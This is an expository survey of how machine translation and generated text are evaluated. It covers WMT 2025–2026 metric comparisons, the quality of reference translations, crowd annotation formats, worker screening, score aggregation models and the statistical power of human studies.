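A learned metric such as COMET-22 converts the source, output and reference into embeddings and uses them to predict the score a person would give. Its developers trained it on human scores for translations from earlier WMT competitions. Reference-free versions such as CometKiwi use only the source and output. BERTScore and YiSi-1 also use embeddings, but only to match words of similar meaning between the output and reference.

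In 2025, WMT tested all these kinds of metric, along with surface metrics and LLM judges, on 14 language pairs with professional reference translations and around 20 translation systems per pair. For most language pairs, the human judges marked each translation's errors and then scored it from 0 to 100. The system-level figure below is WMT's soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level figure is how often the metric puts two translations of the same passage in the same order as people do, counting ties.

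| Metric | Kind | Given the reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Surface | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Surface | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Learned | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
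| COMET-22 | Learned | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control, given only the output | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

chrF beat the learned metrics at both levels and beat GPT-4.1 on single segments. TER was not among the baselines, so chrF and BLEU are the nearest thing to a result for edit distance. They share its dependence on the reference's exact wording, but they don't count edits, and there's no guarantee that TER would have done as well.

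The segment-level scores are less impressive than the ranking suggests. Sentinel-cand is a control that gets neither the source nor the reference, so it can't detect mistranslations and can only score whether the output looks like good text. It still scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1 and only 0.06 less than chrF. A second control, which gets only the source and so can't distinguish two translations of the same passage, scored 0.193.

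The comparison between chrF and GPT-4.1 was uneven, because chrF had a professional translation to compare with and GPT-4.1 did not. Having a reference also helped TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The version without the reference scored 0.499 on single segments, and the version with it scored 0.549, about the same as chrF. So a professional reference was valuable in 2025, even without a surface metric.

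The WMT organisers also worked out how large a score gap between two systems has to be to be meaningful, which these accuracy figures don't show. Two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points for an 80% chance that human judges would also find a significant difference, but by only 0.87 points for an 80% chance that the BLEU difference was itself statistically significant. For chrF, the two thresholds were 2.8 and 0.66. A developer whose new system gains 1.5 BLEU points can therefore be fairly confident that the gain in BLEU is real, but much less confident that people would see any improvement.

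### Why it might have happened

The organisers called the segment-level result surprising and offered several possible explanations. They had picked difficult source texts, using a program that estimates how hard a text is to translate. The segments were as long as paragraphs, which left fewer of them per language pair. There were also more languages than before, with a wider range of translation quality.

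Length and language seem especially plausible reasons for the learned metrics' poor results. COMET-22's training data comes mostly from 2017 to 2019, when WMT's segments were single sentences, and the organisers note that trained metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains. chrF counts characters and requires no training, so it has no training data for paragraphs or Bhojpuri to differ from. Harmless differences in wording are also more likely to even out over a longer passage.

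Two other explanations were easier to test. When the organisers replaced soft pairwise accuracy with the plain version, chrF's system-level score fell only from 0.789 to 0.783. When they removed translation systems that developers might have tuned to a metric, COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, at 0.786. Tuning therefore explains most of COMET-22's deficit at system level, but not chrF's high score.

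The way WMT chose passages for human scoring may have helped chrF too. To save effort, the organisers had people score only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. The selection compared the systems' outputs with each other and not with the reference, so it wasn't circular in the obvious sense. But it would tend to exclude passages that every system translated in nearly the same words, even if one system dropped a "not", and a surface metric is most likely to fail in such cases. How much the selection raised chrF's score, if at all, is unknown because the other half of the inputs has no human scores.

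### What changed in 2026

WMT repeated the exercise in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) quotes the official results for the eight language pairs that the organisers asked everyone to prioritise.

| Metric | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Surface | 0.890 | 0.601 |
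| spBLEU | Surface | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| GEMBA-Poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Learned | 0.822 | 0.540 |

As in 2025, chrF beat the older learned metrics at system level, where it was also close behind the best LLM judges. On single segments, it nearly matched COMET-22 but lost the lead it had held over LLM judges in 2025. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it easily without using a reference, but the judge built on Llama 3.3, an older model, did not beat it.

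Language models had probably improved, but WMT also changed how it scores the metrics on single segments. The 2025 measure gave the same credit for every pair of translations that a metric ranked in the right order, however close the two were. The 2026 measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, takes pairs of translations of the same passage and correlates the gaps between their human scores with the gaps between their metric scores.

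Suppose people give three translations 90, 88 and 20 points. A metric that gives them 70, 72 and 10 orders one of the three pairs wrongly, so its accuracy is 67%. Its Pairwise Difference Pearson is nearly 1, because people scored the two translations in that pair only two points apart. A metric that gives them 52, 50 and 49 orders every pair correctly, but its Pairwise Difference Pearson is lower because it scores the terrible translation almost as high as the others. A judge that detects serious errors but can't reliably rank two good translations will do much better on the 2026 measure than on the 2025 one. This could explain part of the reversal, and the segment-level numbers from the two years can't be compared directly.

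The human scoring also changed in 2026. Judges saw three systems' translations at once and marked errors in all of them before scoring, a method called contrastive error span annotation. Garland and Berger, who entered a low-cost LLM judge in the competition, point out in *Pterodactyl* (2026) that WMT had never used this method before and that nobody could know in advance how it would affect the results. The competition also had new languages and a new kind of reference, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between the years comes from better models. WMT (2026) again left TER out of its planned baselines.

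Individual human annotators are a weak baseline for judging single segments. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators with English degrees score 651 translations between Chinese and English. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the team used the averages of the revised scores as the reference. On average, an annotator agreed with the reference about which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time. The team's LLM judge matched the reference 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, even though the reference was based on the annotators' own scores.

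The same judge's scores for a translation also varied much less, typically by about 3 points over ten runs, compared with about 16 points across the ten people. Its scores are therefore less noisy, but not necessarily less biased.

### A metric is only as good as its reference

Much of the 2025 data had good references, and surface metrics did noticeably worse where the references were not good. The human judges also scored the references. In five language pairs, including English to Icelandic and English to Estonian, the reference ranked first alone. In three others it was mediocre, placing between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech to German.

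chrF's average system-level agreement with human judgement was 0.152 lower on pairs with mediocre references than on pairs with excellent ones, and BLEU's was 0.151 lower. Agreement fell about as much for YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which match meanings but still depend on the reference. It fell by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1, used without the reference, and rose by more than 0.15 for several weaker language models.

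Some of this must be due to the languages themselves. The pairs with mediocre references involve Russian, Chinese and German, which small language models handle far better than Icelandic or Estonian. That could explain why the weaker models improved, but not why chrF and BLEU got worse. The simplest explanation is that closeness to the reference no longer identifies the best system when several systems translate better than the person who wrote the reference.

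*In the Blind* cites a 2020 study by Freitag and colleagues as evidence that the quality of references affects an evaluation's conclusions, but notes that later work has produced conflicting evidence. The question became more pressing in 2026, when WMT stopped commissioning translations from scratch for this competition. According to WMT's overview of its 2026 evaluation task, some references are now machine translations corrected by a person, and others are "pseudo-references", which programs generate and select.

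For the pseudo-references in *In the Blind*, seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five sets of instructions, producing as many as 26 candidates for each document. Learned metrics that don't need a reference scored the candidates, and a selection program picked one per document, mainly by its MetricX score. GPT-5.5 then revised a few of the weakest choices. In the final set, TranslateGemma translated 809 documents, GPT-5.5 764 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 673, while smaller models supplied most of the rest.

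The researchers also entered their pseudo-references in the translation competition so that people would score them. In languages where the program had kept a translation from a leading model, the pseudo-references scored as well as the strongest systems. In the other languages they scored up to 17 points lower on the 100-point scale, so chrF would have been comparing the best systems' translations with clearly worse ones.

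The references are also biased towards some systems. GPT-5.5 wrote nearly a quarter of them, so a competitor that uses GPT-5.5, or a model with a similar style, is partly compared with its own wording and will need fewer edits than an equally good system with a different style. A corrected machine translation has a milder form of the same bias, because the editor fixes the errors but leaves the rest of the machine's phrasing.

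chrF still reached 0.890 at system level in 2026 with references like these, so they can't have ruined it. The figure covers whole fields of systems, though, some of them much weaker than others. A preference for one model's phrasing matters most when the two systems at the top are nearly equal, and an average over all pairs of systems would hardly register it.

### Doing without a reference

Reference-free metrics avoid all these problems, but they can give high scores to translations in the wrong language. *In the Blind* reports that 154 of the 3,277 translations picked in the first run of its selection program appeared to be in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms because the language detector mistook Indonesian for Malay. For English to Kazakh, 54 of the 198 choices were wrong, nearly all of them fluent Russian, and several of the wrong-language translations had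 the best scores of all the candidates. None of the three learned metrics detected the mistake, so the researchers had to add a separate language check.

Surface metrics were not good at catching such failures in 2025 either, even with a reference in the right language. The WMT organisers tested how well each metric, using a single cutoff, could pick out translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script. They measured this with F1, which is high only if a metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For English to Serbian, chrF's F1 was 17%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human judge. For English to Bhojpuri, the figures were 36%, 61% and 78%.

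Applying one chrF cutoff to every passage is a harder test than ranking translations of the same passage, because chrF scores also depend on how many ways a passage can be worded. But a company that wants to block disastrous translations before customers read them has to use a cutoff, and it usually lacks the reference translation that chrF needs to score new text.

LLM judges also have biases. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* cites studies in which they tended to favour their own output, and warns that they may mark down creative solutions in literary translation. It also reports that reference-free metrics give higher scores to literal translations of idioms. An evaluator who replaces chrF with an LLM judge no longer rewards similarity to a reference, but may reward similarity to the judge's own output instead.

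Some languages still have few alternatives to surface metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combines several automatic metrics for most language pairs but uses only a variant of chrF for Bhojpuri and Maasai.

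## How crowd judgements are collected and combined

A judge's score depends on what she sees and which question she answers. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces how WMT's practice has changed. In 2006 and 2007 its judges rated each translation separately for accuracy and fluency. From 2008 they ranked several translations of the same sentence, and from 2017 they scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100. More recently they have marked the errors before giving a score.

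The rating format can change how translations rank. Judges who gave plain 0–100 scores to a set of English–German translations from 2023 put the human translation in the second-best group. Experts who marked and classified every error in the same translations put the human translation clearly ahead of all the systems.

These studies take work to set up, and many researchers don't run them. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 conference papers from 2025 on translation models and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

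### Choosing or ranking outputs

Pairwise choices are easy for workers because they don't have to decide what a score like 60 out of 100 means. They also pick up small differences, since a worker can often say which of two summaries she prefers even when she would give both the same mark out of five. But each choice records only which text won and not by how much, so a medical chatbot whose answers are slightly better nine times out of ten and dangerous the tenth time wins 90% of its comparisons.

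Researchers also have to decide whether to allow ties. If they don't, a worker who sees no difference has to guess, which adds noise. Allowing ties makes the win rate depend on how the analyst counts them. If System A wins 40% of comparisons, System B wins 25% and the rest are ties, A's win rate is 62% when the analyst drops the ties and 57.5% when each tie counts as half a win. Workers also differ in how large a difference they will still call a tie.

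The number of pairs grows quickly, since n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compared nine sources of text (eight set-ups of the language model GPT-2, plus human writers), which makes 36 pairs. It collected 90 judgements per pair, or 3,240 in all, from 214 Mechanical Turk workers. At 40 cents per judgement, that comes to about $1,300 before Amazon's fees.

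The E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for programs that describe restaurants, had 21 systems including the organisers' own, which made 210 pairs to compare. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers therefore ranked five randomly chosen outputs for the same input, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives ten pairwise comparisons, and the worker reads five texts instead of the twenty needed for ten separate comparisons.

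The ten pairwise results from a ranking of five outputs aren't independent, because a worker who misreads one output can get up to four of them wrong. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 rankings for naturalness, which imply more than 42,000 pairwise results. Even so, the rankings separated the 21 systems into only five groups, and the second-best group contained 13 systems.

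Longer lists could save even more effort. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) simulated judges putting 1,000 texts in order. Three rounds of ranking ten texts at a time recovered the true order about as well as 24 rounds of pairwise choices (Spearman correlations of 0.93 and 0.92). This would take an eighth of the effort, assuming that ranking ten texts is no more work than making five pairwise choices. However, a person ranking ten paragraphs would have to keep all of them in mind.

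Rankings have no more absolute meaning than pairwise choices do. The best of five bad outputs still comes first.

### Rating one output at a time

A Likert scale is a short row of labelled points, such as "very poor" to "very good". Each rating takes one click, and the labels give it some absolute meaning. But the steps between labels may not be equal, as *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) points out. This makes an average of the ratings hard to interpret. Two outputs with the same label also count as equal, even if every worker can see that one is better.

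Direct assessment replaces the labelled points with a scale from 0 to 100, so workers can record small differences. *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) presents the version for crowd workers, which lets each worker develop their own way of scoring. Researchers often filter workers by their agreement with experts, but experts don't always agree with each other, and this method doesn't require workers to agree with them.

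In direct assessment, a worker sees one translation at a time, so she has little to compare it with, and her idea of what deserves a 70 may drift. Kocmi and colleagues note that the scores vary so much that evaluators need more of them per system. They also note that the scores depend more on fluency than on accuracy, which may be why the human translation came second in the 2023 data.

### Rating several outputs side by side

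Crowd workers can compare and score outputs in the same task if they see several together and give each one a score. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested this method on 300 restaurant descriptions, 100 from each of three systems, with three crowd workers per description.

"RankME: Reliable Human Ratings for Natural Language Generation" compares three ways of collecting ratings from crowd workers. The first is a six-point Likert scale. The second is magnitude estimation, in which the worker sees an example with a fixed score and gives an output that seems twice as good twice that score, so the scale has no upper limit. The third is RankME, the paper's own method, which uses the same open scale but has workers rate the systems' outputs relative to one another.

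The table gives the agreement between workers as an intraclass correlation. In each cell, the left figure is for workers who answered all three questions in one task, and the right figure is for workers who answered one question per task.

| Method | Naturalness | Quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | −0.03 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
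| RankME | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.82 |

RankME did best when workers answered one question at a time. But for overall quality, separating the questions helped more than changing the scale. With all three questions on one page, no method got beyond 0.22. Workers seem to have let one answer influence the next. On the Likert scale, naturalness and quality scores correlated at 0.54 when workers gave them together and at about zero when they gave them separately. Separate tasks cost more, though, because somebody has to read every output three times. For informativeness, which workers can check against a list of facts, even the Likert scale gave good agreement.

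Sakaguchi and Van Durme's method, EASL, also shows five items at once and asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each. Its program records what it knows about an item as two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. When a worker gives the item a score s (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), the program adds s to α and 1 − s to β. Its estimate of the item's score is:

estimate = (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2)

After scores of 0.8 and 0.9, α is 2.7 and β is 1.3, so the estimate is 1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.85, the average of the two scores. Any improvement over direct assessment must therefore come from showing workers items together and from how the program chooses those items. The program picks items whose scores are still uncertain and groups them with others of similar quality, since comparing the best with the worst would reveal little.

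In a test on political statements, four EASL scores per statement were about as accurate as six from direct assessment. The test also showed that rankings lose information about where statements fall on the scale. Earlier annotators had placed one statement at 100 (very liberal) and another at 0 (very conservative). EASL put them at 92 and 7, while a method that used only the order of the statements put them at 76 and 30. If every statement had been liberal, their order would not have shown it.

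### Marking the errors before scoring

In error span annotation (ESA), the judge first highlights each mistake in the translation and labels it minor (such as clumsy grammar) or major (such as a changed meaning). She marks omissions with a special tag. She then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with her highlights in view, which makes it harder to overlook a serious mistake in a fluent text.

An older method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also requires a category for each error, such as terminology or style. A common formula then computes the score:

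score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

This formula penalises length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and one twice as long with the same error rate scores −20, although it is no worse to read. One mistake can also count twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation of "entered" has the wrong verb, which makes the auxiliary verb wrong too, so the judge highlights both. A judge who assigns the score directly can allow for this.

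Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from 12 systems and one person. They compared its ranking with the one WMT had obtained from MQM experts, and repeated MQM with new experts as a control. ESA and the repeated MQM each put 94.9% of the 78 pairs in the same order as WMT's experts did. ESA was faster, taking 34 seconds per passage compared with 49 for MQM, and did not require MQM specialists, who earned twice as much per hour. However, the ESA judges were native German speakers who were bilingual or worked as translators, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary crowd.

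A judge's strictness also seems to affect the final score less than it affects the error count. A second group of ESA judges marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the first (1.00 against 0.45), but their average score was slightly higher (84.5 against 81.8).

### Three translations at once

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the side-by-side format that WMT adopted in 2026. The format uses a scale with steps of 5 and a description of what each range of scores means. Professional translators, not crowd workers, judged English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one person, seeing one to four at a time.

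| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Mean disagreement between annotators | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

Annotators took 31% less time per segment when they saw three translations on screen instead of one, and their scores for the same translation were 3 points closer together. They saved some of that time by reading the source text once instead of three times. But they also marked about a fifth fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds, so some of the speed may come from less thorough marking.

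All four rows come from the new interface. A smaller trial compared it with the older ESA interface, showing one translation at a time in both. Annotators took longer with the new interface (167 seconds per segment against 151), but their mean disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Clearer instructions and a better-defined scale can therefore make judgements more consistent without side-by-side comparison.

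Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether a good translation lowers the scores of others shown beside it. A translation lost only about 0.5 points on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. They consider this negligible because it is smaller than most gaps between systems and the program chose at random which translations appeared together. The random grouping is essential, though, because the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when three translations were on screen. If one of those systems had always appeared beside strong rivals, the order could have changed.

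The number of translations on screen had a larger effect on the scores themselves. All ten translators, human and machine, scored higher, by about 4 points on average, with three translations on screen than with one. The human translation gained nearly 6 points and rose from fifth place to third. Scores from different layouts therefore aren't directly comparable, even with the same written definitions.

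### Screening the workers

Crowd judgements are unreliable in any format if the workers don't read the texts. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to find reliable judges of summaries on Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

Two hundred such workers took a qualification test. They studied worked examples, explained the task in their own words and judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. One of the texts contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers, and 62 workers missed it. Only 26 did well enough to take an endurance test, which had ten more tasks and took about an hour, and 12 of them finished it. The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who finished, and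 workers earned only about $2 an hour for the qualification test.

Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, judging how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.534. Among 276 workers who had met only the basic entry requirements, it was 0.080, barely above chance. Requiring a near-perfect approval rate therefore did almost nothing to select workers who agreed with one another.

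The selected workers agreed with each other, but it isn't clear that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their answers and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether they agreed with the experts. One worker who passed both tests submitted scores in less time than most people would need to read the article.

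Checks inside the main task can catch workers who pass a test and then stop trying. One kind of check uses deliberately damaged outputs, as when Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both versions among 100 segments. ESA annotators scored the original higher 86% of the time, and the average scores were 79.5 for the originals and 52.6 for the damaged versions.

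Although the annotators were paid translators and bilingual speakers, they failed 14% of the checks. Rejecting anyone who fails one of five checks would therefore exclude about half of such annotators. Requiring eight correct answers out of ten would keep about 85% of them, while someone answering at random would pass about 5% of the time.

Repeated items test whether a worker scores consistently. Kocmi and colleagues had the same people score the same translations again two months later, and the correlation between the two sets of ESA scores was only 0.40. A worker can honestly change her mind, so a mismatch on one item proves little, but a worker whose two sets of scores are unrelated adds only noise. Repeats can't detect a worker who gives every output 75, because her scores are perfectly consistent. Damaged outputs can, because she fails to score them lower.

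Fixed control items, a small set of outputs that every annotator scores, show who is unusually strict or lenient. Placing some at the start and some at the end also shows whether an annotator's standards have drifted. All these checks use up paid time. If 10% of a study's items are checks, a budget for 1,000 judgements buys 900 useful ones.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient workers

Suppose a strict worker, whose scores average 50 with a spread (standard deviation) of 10, gives Output A 60 points. A lenient worker, whose scores average 80 with a spread of 5, gives Output B 80 points. The raw scores favour B by 20 points. Standardising measures each score against the worker's own habits:

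standardised score = (score − worker's average) ÷ worker's spread

A's standardised score is (60 − 50) ÷ 10 = 1, and B's is (80 − 80) ÷ 5 = 0. A ranks higher after standardisation because its raw score is well above the strict worker's average, while B's equals the lenient worker's average.

Standardising works only if the two workers saw outputs of similar quality. The worker who seems strict may have a low average because most of the outputs she rated were bad. Control items, which both workers rate, can show whether this is the case. If both gave the same 20 control outputs an average of 65, they are equally strict, and their overall averages differ because one saw better outputs than the other. In that case the raw scores correctly favoured B, and standardising introduced the error.

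Without control items, evaluators rely on random assignment to give each worker a similar mixture of outputs. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that this doesn't guarantee balance, since a pessimistic annotator may happen to see one system's outputs more often than another's. The risk is greatest for workers who do only a few tasks. If a worker's scores have a spread of 15, the average of ten scores is typically off by nearly 5 points. If a worker gives nearly every output the same score, the spread is tiny, so dividing by it turns a one-point difference into a large one.

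Standardised scores also lose their absolute meaning. A score of 0 means average for that worker's batch, so if every system improves by 10 points from one year to the next, the standardised averages don't change. Side-by-side formats need standardisation less, because a strict worker is equally strict with everything on her screen. Zouhar and colleagues average the raw scores.

### Turning pairwise choices into strengths

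The simplest summary of pairwise choices is each system's win rate, but a system that mostly faced weak opponents will have a flattering one. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving every system a strength s and assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal strengths give each system a 50% chance. Solving for the gap gives:

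sᵢ − sⱼ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that i beats j. A 70% win rate means a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. An evaluator can therefore rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them.

Real results rarely fit exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are compared 100 times per pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times and A beats C 80 times. The best fit puts A 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C. It predicts 68, 68 and 82 wins, close to the observed counts, and each system's predicted total wins equal its actual total.

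Predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes none of them. Like the choices they are estimated from, strengths are therefore relative, and the leader of a weak group can have the same strength as the leader of a strong one. A system that has never lost has no finite best estimate, because a higher strength always fits its results better. Haak and Schaer's version adds a small constant to keep the estimates finite.

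A common extension for ties, which Sakaguchi and Van Durme use, adds a number θ that sets how often workers call a draw. With πᵢ = e^sᵢ, the chance that i wins becomes:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + θπⱼ)

When θ is 1, there are no ties. When θ is 1.5, two equal systems each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%.

The Elo system from chess, which some public leaderboards have borrowed, predicts wins in the same way but updates the ratings after every comparison, so its ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once was more accurate than Elo in every condition.

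All these methods give each system a single score. If readers prefer A to B for its style, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, no set of scores can reproduce the results. The three fitted scores will be equal, although most readers have a clear preference in each pair.

### Estimating how reliable each worker is

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each worker is without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose the workers have to label outputs as good or bad. The method then goes as follows:

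1. Take the majority label for each output as a first guess.
2. For each worker, work out how often she says "good" for outputs that the current guess labels good, and how often for those it labels bad.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, suppose good and bad outputs are equally common. One worker, who is right 90% of the time, says an output is good, while two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say it is bad. The first worker's answer multiplies the odds that the output is good by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and each of the other answers multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. The final odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the output is good, although the majority said it was bad.

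Keeping separate rates for good and bad outputs also makes it possible to use a lenient worker's answers. If she says "good" for 95% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, her "good" raises the odds that an output is good by a factor of only 1.9. But she rarely calls a good output bad, so her "bad" lowers those odds by a factor of 10.

The method needs many answers per worker, and Mechanical Turk workers often do only a few tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried a related method called MACE, which estimates each worker's competence, on their 276 lightly screened workers, who had done about two tasks each. Keeping only workers with a competence score above 0.5 raised alpha from 0.080 to 0.380, but left just 19% of them. A threshold of 0.7 raised alpha to 0.754, but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no judgements. Screening workers beforehand was cheaper, because the researchers had already paid for the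 answers that MACE discarded.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If most workers prefer longer answers regardless of content, the method treats the longer answers as the correct choices and underestimates the accuracy of the few workers who don't share that preference. Biases shared across the crowd therefore have to be corrected in other ways.

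### How many judgements a small difference needs

The power of a study is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with about 30% for a study of 25 people.

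The number of pairwise judgements needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the margin above 50%. The table gives the figures for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The costs assume each judgement takes a minute and workers earn $12 an hour, the rate Prolific recommends.

| True share who prefer the better system | Judgements needed | Cost before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | $17 |
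| 60% | 194 | $39 |
| 55% | 783 | $157 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | $980 |

Detecting a preference half as far from 50% takes four times as many judgements. Mei and colleagues found that recent papers used a median of 170 items, which would be enough to detect a preference of about 61% with one choice per item.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the same chatbot. If 65% of people actually prefer the better chatbot, every significant result in its favour will overstate its lead. When researchers publish only significant results, the published differences will be too large.

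Ratings are more complicated, because workers differ in strictness and outputs differ in quality. Card and colleagues estimated these variations from several large datasets and used them to generate thousands of simulated studies with a known difference between two systems. The power of a design is the share of its simulated studies that find the difference. In the 2019 conference papers they surveyed, the most common design had three workers rate 100 outputs. With the variation typical of most of their datasets, that design could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more on a 100-point scale. Even with much less variation, detecting a 5-point difference with 100 outputs required ten or more workers per output.

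When comparing two systems with a fixed number of judgements, it is more efficient to collect one judgement on each of many inputs than several on each of fewer inputs. Suppose the gap between the systems varies by 20 points from one input to the next, and a worker's estimate of the gap on any one input is typically off by another 20. Three judgements on each of 100 inputs leave a typical error of 2.3 points in the average gap, while one judgement on each of 300 inputs leaves 1.6. Repeated judgements are still useful for measuring agreement or scoring single outputs.

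The number of different workers also limits how precise the result can be. If workers' preferences for one system over the other vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error with three workers is 5.8 points, no matter how many outputs they judge. With 30 workers, it is 1.8 points. Card and colleagues' advice to use more workers per output helps partly because it brings more people into the study.

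In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) judge an evaluation design by how likely a repeat of the study is to rank the systems the same way. They caution that a change that makes the ranking more stable could also move it further from the true one. For example, a panel of three like-minded friends might produce the same ranking every time, while a random sample of readers would choose a different winner.

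## Experiments that expose annotator bias, and the remedies

Researchers look for annotator bias by comparing the crowd's answers with those of better-informed judges, or by varying one feature of a text, such as its tone or its position on the screen, and checking whether the scores change. They can't find a bias that workers share by measuring how often the workers agree, or remove it by hiring more of them.

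### Rating stories with nothing to compare them with

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate the openings of short stories. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and the language model GPT-2 generated another 200 from the same prompts. Three people scored each story from one to five on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. Many of GPT-2's stories soon strayed from the prompt, so careful readers should have scored them lower.

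The workers all came from English-speaking countries and had long records of approved work. The first row gives a range for the human stories because three separate groups of workers rated them.

| Raters and layout | Coherence (human / GPT-2) | Relevance (human / GPT-2) | Enjoyment (human / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
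| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time hardly distinguished the two kinds. Workers who saw a human story next to GPT-2's version did, and the gaps in their scores were about two thirds as large as the teachers'. (Everyone gave the two kinds similar marks for grammar, which GPT-2 usually got right.)

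The teachers' advantage came from comparison as well as expertise. The same three teachers rated all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they had 200 human stories to compare GPT-2's with. Each group of workers was new to the task, and most workers rated only one or two stories. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, describes a more general form of this problem, in which people who see a text on its own may not think of better alternatives and so rate it too highly.

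Showing the stories together corrected much of this bias but did not reduce the noise. The side-by-side workers still agreed little about individual stories, with Krippendorff's alpha between −0.04 and 0.20.

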